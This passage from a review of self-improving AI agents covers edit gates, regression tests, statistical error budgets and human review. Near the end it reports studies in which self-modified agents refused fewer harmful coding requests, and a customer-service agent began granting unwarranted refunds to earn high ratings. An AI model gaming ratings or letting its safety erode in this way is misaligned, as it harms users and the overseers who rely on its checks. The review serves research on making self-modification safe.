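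These differences disappeared when the system made several edits in a row. He ran eight-step loops with Qwen3-4B, using either whole rewrites or one-module edits. At each step, the editor received a random failure of the current agent, and the system kept the new version unless it scored lower on the separate questions. He also ran GEPA with the same testing budget as the whole-rewrite loop. GEPA is an established program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on sample runs, and it keeps a varied set of good versions.

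With the planted rule, whole rewrites gained 14.5 points on average, one-module edits 13.3 and GEPA 14.4. Without it, the changes were +0.4, +0.6 and −0.3 points, respectively.

All three methods gained by removing the rounding rule, which may explain why they ended with similar scores. If each step has a 40% chance of removing a fault, eight steps have a 98% chance of removing it. A method that finds the fault sooner has no lasting advantage when there is nothing else to repair. An agent with many faults would be a better test of whether small steps build on each other. Each loop also had only eight runs per parent, and GEPA had only four, so differences of a point or two could easily have gone undetected.

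### Repairing a draft or starting again

Discarding a draft and starting again is an even larger change than rewriting it. Researchers have compared starting again with repairing the draft on ordinary programming problems. Those experiments concern answers to single tasks, not lasting self-edits, but they show that a fair comparison must count the computing time used by each repair, since that time could have gone to a fresh attempt.

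*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repairing drafts with writing new ones, using the same total number of programs for each. When GPT-4 wrote 10 drafts for a problem and repaired each one once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent drafts. When it wrote 2 drafts and tried 10 repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent drafts. A larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right, and repeatedly repairing a bad draft tends to waste attempts.

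Better information about the fault again made correction more worthwhile, which fits the point about reasoned edits. When human programmers explained the faults to GPT-4, the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models, though the newest, such as Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, date from 2025. Repair raised every model's final success rate, and its advantage over fresh attempts was greater for more capable models. Most of the gain came early. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 86.6% to 95.7% with the first repair and reached only 96.3% after three more.

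The models corrected about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, which the error message identifies, but only about 45% of the cases where a program ran and gave a wrong answer. The problems were easy by current standards. The models also saw errors from the same tests that decided whether they had succeeded, and a coding agent that edits itself rarely gets such direct feedback.

#### Evolution against simple sampling

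Comparisons of whole search systems come closer to self-modification. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three systems that repeatedly improve programs with language models against two much simpler methods. The three systems were ShinkaEvolve, a general system; AIDE, which specialises in machine learning competitions; and ADAS, which designs harnesses. One simple method asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. The other worked in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. For ShinkaEvolve and AIDE, the table shows how often each simple method did at least as well as the more complex system.

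| Type of problem | Limit for every method | Complex system | Independent programs | Programs in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Building on earlier programs clearly helped in the machine learning competitions, where independent attempts mostly did worse than AIDE. It helped less with the mathematical problems, and on the optimisation problems independent attempts did as well as attempts made in rounds. ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem, so some of those results may be due to luck.

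Gideoni and colleagues suggest two explanations for ShinkaEvolve's poor results on the optimisation problems. ShinkaEvolve sometimes changes only parts of a file, which may use up a small budget before the program has improved much. It also works strictly on one program after another, which may commit it to a bad line of development. They did not test these explanations separately.

For one mathematical problem, where the goal was to make a number as small as possible, changing the formulation mattered far more than the choice of search method. Every method improved the best earlier result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The systems could not have made that change through any series of small edits, because they were not able to edit the formulation.

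Gideoni and colleagues also compared ShinkaEvolve and ADAS with independent sampling on a task closer to what self-editing agents do, designing harnesses for competition mathematics questions. The evolved harnesses and the best of 50 independent designs both scored more than 10 points lower on new questions than on the ones used to choose them, and both did worse than a majority vote over several answers.

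The methods had chosen harnesses that scored well partly by luck, as Kimura's objection would suggest. When the researchers tested each chosen harness ten times, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent designs. They got a better harness by retesting the most promising designs on more questions before choosing one. It performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. With such noisy tests, better measurement helped more than a more elaborate editing method.

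### Getting stuck

Small steps can also miss improvements that require several edits at once. Suppose the invented agent's file-search tool returns plain text, and the rest of the harness reads this text line by line. Structured records would be more reliable, but switching to them requires editing both the tool and the code that reads its output. Either edit alone breaks the search. A system that tests each edit separately and keeps only improvements will reject both, even though making them together would be an improvement.

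The system is then at a *local optimum*, a version that no single small change can improve. It could escape by making both edits at once, which a language model can do if it understands how the parts depend on each other. It could also archive the broken version and make the second edit to it later.

An archive therefore weakens the case against large changes. If a rewrite fails, the system loses the work of writing and testing it but still has the parent. It can also try several small edits to the parent while it continues to work on the rewrite. Without an archive or some kind of gate, every bad edit becomes the starting point for the next edit, as in the DGM variant that always edited its latest agent and hardly improved.

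The difficulty is to decide which weak versions deserve another chance. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, describe a system, GEA, that gives each agent in its archive the score

performance × √novelty

Performance is the share of tasks an agent solves, and novelty measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of the four most similar agents. An agent with a performance of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.04 gets a score of 0.12. One with a performance of 0.45 and a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.18, so GEA would choose it over the stronger agent because the tasks it solves differ more from those that similar agents solve.

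GEA also addresses a weakness of archives with separate branches. If one branch discovers a better file editor and another a better search tool, neither gets the other's tool. GEA selects two parents at a time and shows each the code changes and failure logs of both. Each parent then produces a child that can combine what the two have learned.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with a system modelled on the DGM that produced the same number of agents. GEA scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for the other system, and 88.3% on Polyglot, against 68.3%. Both systems switched to a stronger language model for the last third of the SWE-bench run and the second half of the Polyglot run, so their gains over the starting scores do not come from self-edits alone. Because both switched at the same points, the switch cannot explain the gap between them. But the systems differ in how they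 choose parents as well as in what their agents share, so the comparison does not show how much of GEA's lead comes from combining discoveries.

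## How is a bad edit stopped before it is kept?

An archive helps a system recover from a bad edit, but a gate can stop the edit before anything builds on it. Without its gates, ELITE's average score fell below that of the agent it started from.

Checking that a program loads takes seconds, running a large test takes hours, and a careful review takes up a person's working time, so it makes sense to run the quickest checks first. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, about half the children could no longer edit code, and each one that a quick check removed meant at least 10 fewer benchmark tasks to run.

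### Does the child run, and can it still edit?

The check that needs the least compute starts the child and calls its tools. In the invented file-search tool, this would catch the undefined variable on line 12. A check that only loads the program could miss it, because Python doesn't report an undefined variable inside a function until it runs that line. Calling the tools still misses any fault that produces a wrong answer instead of a crash.

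The edited system must next complete a short trial task, which checks that its parts still work together. This would catch an edit that makes a search tool return structured records when the harness still expects plain text.

A self-editing system also has to check that the child can still edit itself. Suppose an edit makes all files read-only to prevent accidents. The child could still answer questions about contracts, but it could never edit itself again, even to undo the damage. Asking the child to make a trivial change to a copy of itself would catch this problem. The test would miss a child that can still edit but writes worse edits, because that loss appears only in later generations.

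### Does it still do the old tasks?

Regression testing reruns tasks that the parent could do. It would catch the lost answer-format line in He's first study, but not the search tool's failure on large files.

Rerunning old tasks for every child takes a lot of compute, so some systems rerun fewer of them. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of self-improving harnesses, describes ActiveSaddler, which concentrates its tests on groups of unsolved tasks to avoid retesting those the agent already passes. However, a gate can't detect a regression on a task that it doesn't rerun.

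Regression testing is central to the system described in *Self-Harness* (Hangfan Zhang, Shao Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In each round, a language model with fixed weights works on a set of tasks using its current harness. The system then groups the failed runs, a step the researchers call weakness mining. Two failures share a group only if they match in what the benchmark's checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general habit behind that behaviour. Two runs that both timed out can therefore end up in different groups. One agent may have kept repeating a failing command while the other explored without ever writing a file, and these habits need different repairs.

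The same model then reads a summary of the groups, starting with those that are common and look repairable. Its input also includes behaviour it should preserve and edits it has already tried. It writes several small edits, each aimed at one group and limited to the part of the harness that needs changing.

The system tests each child on the tasks that supplied the failures and on a second set whose records the model never sees. If a and b are the changes in the number of successes on the two sets, the child passes when

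a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0

An edit that gains ten successes on one set but loses one on the other fails. If several edits pass, the system merges them.

The researchers used 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with two attempts at each. The percentages imply that 43 tasks supplied failures and 21 were used only to decide whether to keep an edit.

| Model | Tasks that supplied failures | Tasks used only by the gate |
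|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

Small edits produced these gains. MiniMax M2.5 kept three of them. One told the agent to create a first version of the required output file early, another corrected a format label for images, and the third interrupted the agent after 50 tool calls and told it to choose the smallest remaining step.

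Hangfan Zhang and colleagues call the second set held-out, but its results determined which edits were kept, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated. Both columns rose for every model, as expected when the gate rejects any edit that lowers either one. An edit with no effect would pass at least about one time in four, because each set has about an even chance of not showing a loss.

Luck could easily explain the smallest gains, such as GLM-5's 1.5 points on the gate's tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which is one more success in 66 attempts. It can't explain the largest, such as the same model's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on the gate's tasks in AppWorld. The published algorithm also adopts a merged harness before testing it, so a harmful interaction between two good edits would not show up until the next round.

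### How much of a gain is luck?

A gate that accepts any rise needs some way to tell a real gain from chance. Suppose that parent and child each try the same m tasks once, and that the child repairs r of them and breaks b. Then

gain = (r − b) / m

standard error ≈ √(r + b − (r − b)² / m) / m

This is the general formula for paired tests, simplified for tasks that either pass or fail.

A typical edit in the DGM's SWE-bench run repaired 7 of 58 tasks and broke 6. The net gain is 1/58, or 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of √12.98 / 58, or about 6.2 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 14.

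Testing on more tasks narrows this range, but slowly. The edit changed the result on 13 of the 58 tasks, or 22.4%. At that rate, the sample-size formula from the comparison of small and large edits gives 7.85 × 0.224 / 0.02², or about 4,400 tasks, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level.

Choosing the best of several edits makes the problem worse. If a system tests 20 edits on the 58 tasks and none has any real effect, the best one will still appear to gain about 11 points on average. A gate based only on that score would accept the edit.

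Luck affects such a score in two ways. An agent may solve a task that it would usually fail, and the benchmark may happen to contain many tasks that suit a particular edit. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks removes the first kind of luck, but only new tasks remove the second. A system that selects on one benchmark for many rounds collects edits that suit those tasks, and its score becomes less predictive of how it will do on others. The DGM's Polyglot agent, which did worse on the full benchmark than on the tasks used in its run, may be an example.

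### Does it gain on tasks the editor never saw?

A test on reserved tasks can catch an edit that works only on the tasks used to develop it. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* is a model with 27 billion weights that carries out household tasks in a text simulation, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Between stretches of work, it has sessions called nights in which it can edit its weights and compare the edited model with the unedited one. The system labels any difference within two standard errors as noise. Before keeping an edit, the agent can ask once for a paired test on 256 tasks that it could not use during the night.

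On the fourth night, the agent completed more tasks with an edit than without it in its own small tests, but the difference never exceeded two standard errors. The gain was not confirmed on the reserved tasks. The agent concluded that it had probably fitted the edit to its practice tasks, and withdrew it.

The second night had gone better. The agent was wasting about a third of its steps in practice because it reached the 512-token limit while still reasoning, and so took no action. Its first edits had no clear effect, and one to an early layer seemed to make its replies longer. The agent reversed that edit's direction and strengthened it, and five of its tests then showed a clear drop in wasted steps. On the reserved tasks, the share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. It fell by almost the same amount on held-out tasks, where the completion rate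 rose from 41.6% to 45.2%.

The agent could detect this improvement because it measured wasted steps as well as completed tasks. In the held-out comparison, 27.4% of paired runs changed from failure to success or the reverse. At that rate, the standard error for completed tasks in a single run of 256 tasks is about 3.3 points, so the agent would probably have missed the 3.6-point gain using that measure alone. There are far more steps than tasks, so a change in how many steps the agent wastes is easier to detect.

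An edit can pass the gate if it clearly reduces the targeted fault and the completion rate does not clearly fall. With this standard error, a five-point fall would usually look like noise, so the gate could pass an edit that causes one.

The final check on the reserved tasks also rejected an edit by the 9-billion-weight version, which had changed two parts of its weights without requesting a single test. However, these results come from the system's own designers, and the larger agent kept only one edit in four nights. The checks also weren't fully independent, because each used 256 of the same 300 reserved tasks, so any two had at least 212 tasks in common.

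*Recursive Self-Editing* uses more problems but a looser rule for keeping an edit. Its system, Selfwrite, has a 27-billion-parameter model write eight candidate edits to its weights in each generation. Every edited model tries each of 500 hidden mathematics problems four times. The best one replaces the current model if it scores higher by any amount.

Over five generations, accuracy on the problems the gate uses rose by 2.50 points, from 73.95% to 76.45%. The first four generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points. The fifth gained nothing, so under the paper's rule the run accepted four edits. On 500 held-out problems, accuracy rose by only 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%.

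Some of this difference probably comes from selection, since the system used the gate's problems to pick the winner in every generation. The rule required so little improvement that the system kept the third edit for a gain of 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000. The held-out result is better evidence because it had no influence on which edits the system kept. But it comes from a single run, and the results table gives no margin of error.

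### Fresh tasks and reused tests

Testing each edit on new tasks would prevent a system from fitting its edits to the test, but the tasks would soon run out. Selfwrite had a pool of 14,738 problems, enough for three edits if each test used 4,400.

A system that has to reuse its tasks can instead limit what it learns from them. Organisers of machine learning competitions had already faced this problem, because contestants repeatedly submit answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant submits 100 sets of random answers. About half will score slightly above 50% and half slightly below. The contestant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all 100 sets on each question. The result will score about 60% on this test but only 50% on new questions.

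*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a defence. If a new score beats the contestant's previous best by more than a margin η, the leaderboard reports it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old best. With a margin of 5 points, the contestant who guesses at random will most likely see 50% every time and learn nothing about which guesses were better.

The method works because the reported score cannot rise very often. With a margin of 5 points, it can rise only about 20 times, however many attempts the contestant makes. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions to a test with n questions, the error in the best reported score is, with high probability, at most a constant times

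(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With ordinary scores, the error can grow with √k, which is much faster.

This guarantee is weak for small tests. With 500 tasks and 100 submissions, the expression is about 0.28, or 28 percentage points, before multiplying by the constant. But the guarantee is for the worst case. In a real competition that Blum and Hardt analysed, contestants overfitted little even with ordinary scores, and the two kinds of leaderboard gave similar results. A self-editing system that selects on every score may come closer to the worst case than those contestants did.

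According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if someone submits through M accounts, the number of test questions needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly in proportion to M/ε³. An archive with eight branches, each keeping its own record of its best score, could create the same problem as eight accounts.

The Ladder can also hide real progress. With a margin of 5 points, it would have rejected all four of Selfwrite's accepted edits.

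### A budget for errors

Even with fresh tasks for every test, a system that tests many edits will eventually accept a bad one. If 20 worthless edits each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit this total risk. They replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and divide a fixed risk δ among all the tests the system will ever run. One of their schedules gives test number k a risk of

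αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting an edit that brings no improvement is at most 5%. The system has to reserve each share before it sees the results, and a failed test uses up its share too.

One version of the test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. Each task the child repairs multiplies the stake by 1 + λ, and each task it breaks multiplies the stake by 1 − λ. The child passes if the stake reaches 1/αₖ. With λ set to 0.5, a child that breaks nothing needs 10 repairs to pass the first test and 19 to pass the tenth. The DGM's typical edit, with 7 repairs and 6 broken tasks, would end with a stake of 0.27. If a child is no better than its parent, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 1/αₖ is at most αₖ.

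The guarantee holds only if the system chooses the edit before it draws the test tasks, and if those tasks represent what the edit is meant to improve. The editor must also be unable to change the test, its data or the record of the budget. The guarantee covers only the qualities that the test measures.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that repeatedly adjusted a numerical calculation. When the program accepted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one edit that brought no improvement. With the error budget, no run included such an edit, and the final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% without it. The budget required 8.9 times as many comparisons. But an ordinary 5% test for each edit also accepted no such edits, and it needed slightly fewer comparisons than the budget.

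In one set of simulated runs, using the budget instead of separate 5% tests cut the share of runs with a non-improving edit from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all of the reduction came from edits that had no effect rather than from harmful ones. The system also missed more good edits and ended with lower performance.

Small gains become especially hard to accept as the budget shrinks. In the simulation, the test had a 28.7% chance at the 5% level of accepting an edit with a gain of 0.10, but only a 4.6% chance at the level used for the tenth test. Even the best possible test with the same number of observations would have had less than a 15% chance at that stricter level.

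The only certified test on a trained model covered two changes to an image classifier. The first gained 11.9 points on 25,000 sampled images and passed. The second had gained 0.43 points during development but lost 0.02 points in the new test, so the system rejected it. The changes were different learning rates for further training, not edits written by the model. The revised paper no longer counts several successes from its earlier experiments as certified improvements because the available evidence does not support them.

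### The good edits that gates reject

A gate that rejects every edit never keeps a bad one, but it also allows no progress. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared five gates on both bad edits kept and progress made. They tested the gates on agents that edited their harnesses for 30 rounds, using two language models and three benchmarks of reading and programming questions.

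The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad edits among those accepted, which is less strict than trying to prevent any. Each time it accepts an edit, it can use a less strict test later. A language model also rates how promising each edit looks and gives promising ones a larger share of the remaining budget. The results in the table are averages over all six combinations of model and benchmark, with five runs of each.

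| Gate | Accepted edits that did not help | Good edits accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE, a separate statistical test for each edit | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| Shared error budget, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| Shared error budget, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

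The two gates with a shared error budget follow Wu and colleagues' approach. The gates avoided mistakes by rejecting almost every edit. Together they accepted three across all runs.

The loosest gate's final gain was only 1.2 points below TRUST's, even though nearly half the edits it accepted brought no improvement. It also accepted about half of the good edits, and many of the bad edits it accepted presumably did little harm. But on the programming benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its largest drop during a run averaged 8.5 points.

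TRUST finished first despite rejecting about six out of seven good edits. This may be because a useful idea often gets another chance in a later round, whereas a bad edit stays once the system accepts it. TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings in the comparison, it is only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted edits will lower the true score by 10 points or more. Gao and colleagues designed TRUST themselves. They measured performance on 300 held-out examples, so chance probably affected which small edits counted as good or bad.

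### Does a person approve?

People review edits more slowly than automated tests do, so it makes sense to show them only the edits that have passed every other check. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, a reviewer would have seen five accepted children instead of about 70 trial edits.

A reviewer can catch faults that no test covers, such as the search tool's limit on file size, and can reject an edit that gets a higher score by turning off a permission check.

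Edits to weights are much harder to judge. The edit from the household agent's second night multiplied one component of one layer's output by eleven. A person can read the three lines of code that did this and can undo the change, but cannot tell from the code how the agent will behave.

Code is easier to review, but reviewers may not keep up with the amount that AI systems write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that were merged. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

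After ten months, the company had nearly reached its target, attributing about 90% of pull requests to AI. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

The rates of later reversals and of fixes after merging stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sharp drop in quality. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people missed, or human review may never have caught many of them. Some faults may also take longer to appear. A flat rate is less reassuring when the number of changes doubles, because reversals double too. The study covers one company's developers working on an ordinary software product, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that edit themselves.

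AI development shows similar signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line still. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Fewer comments do not prove that reviewers understand less, but approval from someone who has not read an edit adds little protection.

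Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a change understand it. An independent auditor would select a piece of work and ask them to explain, without help from AI, its design, what the code does and how they produced it. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend their unit's permission to release anything. Auditing only a sample reduces the work involved, but most edits would go through without this check.

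## What happens to errors that pass the tests?

A gate that stops most harmful edits will still let one through eventually. Suppose that 30% of proposed edits are harmful and the gate passes a tenth of those. Each round then has a 3% chance of adding a harmful edit, and the chance of at least one in 50 rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

To bring this below 5%, the gate could pass only about one harmful edit in 300. An error budget can enforce such a limit, but only for the qualities the test measures.

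The calculation also assumes that the gate misses faults at random. But a gate is likely to miss the same kinds of fault every time, because the gaps in its tests stay the same.

### Why some errors appear late

The simplest gap is a missing task. The file-search tool that skips large files would pass any number of tests on small ones.

Other faults do no harm until a later edit exposes them. Suppose the agent speeds up its search tool by storing the text of every file it reads. This works while the agent only reads files. Then another edit lets it amend the contracts in those files, and the search tool starts returning the old wording. Each edit passed its own tests, and anyone who looks only at the latest one will blame it instead of the earlier change to the search tool.

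An edit can also leave the score unchanged but make later edits worse. If the agent shortens its logs to save tokens, it may solve just as many tasks as before but have less evidence the next time it has to diagnose a failure. The agent then improves more slowly than it would have, which is hard to notice without a second copy of the agent for comparison.

### Undoing edits that do not pay off

One response is to keep judging an edit after accepting it. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a method that keeps evaluating every edit, and can undo it, for as long as the system runs.

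Before the system changes a part of itself, it saves the old part on a stack, a store from which it always takes the newest item first. From time to time it runs a check and leaves a marker on the stack with the time and the total reward so far. Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t. Let t′ be the time of the newest marker and t″ the time of the marker below it, or zero if there is none. The system keeps the edits it has made since t′ if

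(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″)

The system checks whether reward has come in faster since the newest marker than since the one before it. If it has not, the system restores the saved parts, removes the marker and checks the next pair. It stops when the condition holds or no markers are left.

Suppose an agent gets one point for each task it solves. It makes edit A just after a check at hour 100, and edit B just after a check at hour 200. At hour 300, it runs another check:

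| Period up to hour 300 | Tasks solved | Hours | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 370 | 300 | 1.23 |
| Since edit A | 270 | 200 | 1.35 |
| Since edit B | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |

The rate since B is lower than the rate since A, so the agent undoes B. The rate since A is higher than the rate since the start, so the agent keeps A. B's results in any test before the agent adopted it make no difference.

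Because every rate is measured up to the present, an early edit gets credit for later improvements it made possible, but also blame for later damage. If the agent had solved only 40 tasks after B, the rates would be 0.40 tasks per hour since B, 0.95 since A and 0.97 since the start. The agent would undo both edits, although A had raised the rate from 1.0 to 1.5 before B.

The method counts the time that the system spends on editing itself, which benchmark scores usually leave out. But it has only one history to learn from, so the system may undo a good edit if the tasks then become harder, or keep a bad one if they become easier. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee a steadily rising reward or any particular speed of improvement. They also let the system learn when to run its checks, since rewards can arrive late, but this means a bad edit could postpone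 the check that would remove it.

### Judging a version by its descendants

Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, called the method "very simple but general" and said that it was waiting for rediscovery. He is also one of the researchers behind the HGM, which likewise looks at what follows an edit but uses an archive instead of a stack. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, use the biological term *clade* for a version together with all its descendants. They rate a version by

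successes in its clade / (successes in its clade + failures in its clade)

Suppose version A solved 30 of 50 tasks, and its two children solved 20 of 50 each. A's rating is 70/150, or 47%. Version B solved 25 of 50, but its two children solved 30 of 50 each, so its rating is 85/150, or 57%. The HGM would favour B as the source of the next edit. The choice is partly random so that versions with few results can also be chosen, and it becomes less random as the budget runs out.

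To test whether a version's own score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do, Wenyi Wang and colleagues compared that score with the best result any of its descendants later achieved. They did this for the DGM and for SICA, another coding agent that edits its own code. The table gives correlations, where 1 means that one number perfectly predicts the other along a straight line and 0 means no such predictive relationship. Versions with more test results counted for more.

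| What predicted the descendants' best result | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Score as used by the DGM | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Score as used by SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Clade rating of the HGM | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so the scores explained only about 8% to 20% of it. Noise may account for part of this weakness, because a score from a few dozen tasks is imprecise, and imprecision tends to weaken correlations.

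The clade rating had an advantage over a version's own score because it uses results from descendants. Wenyi Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant, so the rating did not include the result it was supposed to predict. When every version counted equally, the rating's correlation on SWE-bench Verified dropped to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444, while on Polyglot it rose to 0.873.

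The better predictions led to somewhat better agents. From a starting score of 40% on the 60 tasks, the HGM reached 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the DGM and 50.0% for SICA. The lead over the DGM is two tasks. A new version has no descendants, so at first the HGM can judge it only by its own score. A low rating only leads the system to build on another branch; it doesn't identify the faulty edit. Comparing branches also won't reveal a fault that they all inherited from a common ancestor.

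### Forgetting

Both methods notice harm only if it reduces the reward or the score. Some losses build up in abilities that nobody is measuring.

Training a model on new material changes weights that also store older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues observed the effect of this in SEAL, their system in which a model writes its own training data. They gave the model a series of passages to learn. Each passage prompted a new self-edit, after which they retested the model on the earlier passages. Its accuracy on those passages gradually declined but did not collapse.

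A gate that tests only the newest passage would accept all of these edits. Testing old knowledge after each edit may not be enough either. If each edit destroys 1% of the model's remaining knowledge, a test with a few hundred questions will probably not detect the loss, but after 50 edits only about 61% would be left. Comparing the current model with a much earlier version from time to time, as well as with its parent, is safer because the accumulated loss is much easier to detect than the loss from a single edit.

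Another precaution is to leave the original weights unchanged. Kansal and colleagues' agent trains its lessons into a small add-on set of weights, which should make a bad lesson easier to remove. However, lessons that share an add-on can still interfere with each other.

### Safety that nobody was testing

An agent can also become less cautious while it gets better at its work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order of model calls and how the agent combines their results).

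To test memory, the researchers had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of work on SWE-bench Verified and summarise its experience into strategies for later use. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its prompt. To test workflow, they used a search program to improve how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved short coding problems, and made the same kind of harmful requests. They also tried to repair both agents by instructing the memory agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and the workflow agent to consider safety when combining answers.

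| Agent and measure | Before | After self-modification | With added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful program produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful program produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

A gate based on coding scores would not have detected any of this. The improved workflow generated three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but the combining step preferred detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request tends to be the most harmful. The instructions helped a little in both cases, but neither agent returned to its starting level.

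The memory result comes from a comparison with an agent that had no strategies at all, so self-modification in particular may not have caused the lower refusal rate. Pages of coding advice might have the same effect whoever wrote them. For a user, the result is the same either way.

Safety declined at different speeds in different parts of the system. Shao and colleagues tested models that set their own coding tasks and train on them, measuring safety every 10 training steps for 200 steps. The share of safe responses drifted downwards, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

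A customer service agent with a memory changed much more suddenly. It behaved well for most of the first 60 rounds of simulated conversations. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started handing out refunds to get good ratings. One accepted memory was apparently enough to cause the change. The test used only ten questions every ten rounds, so it shows that such a sudden decline can happen but not how often.

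A tool can be safe for the job an agent built it for but dangerous in a later one. In 25 test cases, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive file, and then received a similar job with a hidden risk, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the second jobs went wrong. In 34.5% of all cases, the tool was vulnerable. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new job required. Testing tools before storing them could catch the vulnerable ones, but not the missing checks. The experiment didn't include agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it doesn't show that reuse made failures more common.

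#### Separating self-modification from bad luck

An agent that has modified itself may do something unsafe that it would have done anyway, so *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) ran each test on both a self-modified agent and an unmodified copy. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. They first did everyday tasks with feedback that rewarded completeness and speed, and could edit their instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched off self-editing and gave the agents new tasks in which what they had learned might not apply. For example, an agent that had learned to gather every available detail for a doctor's appointment might now have to write to an employer.

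The modified agents acted unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, and the unmodified copies in none. This contrast overstates the difference between them, because a search program had repeatedly rewritten the test tasks to find ones that the unmodified copy would handle safely and the modified agent would not. Over all the tasks the search tried, the modified agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unmodified copies 833 times (24%). The gap between these rates is a better estimate of the difference, but it is probably still too large, because the search was steering towards tasks that would produce one.

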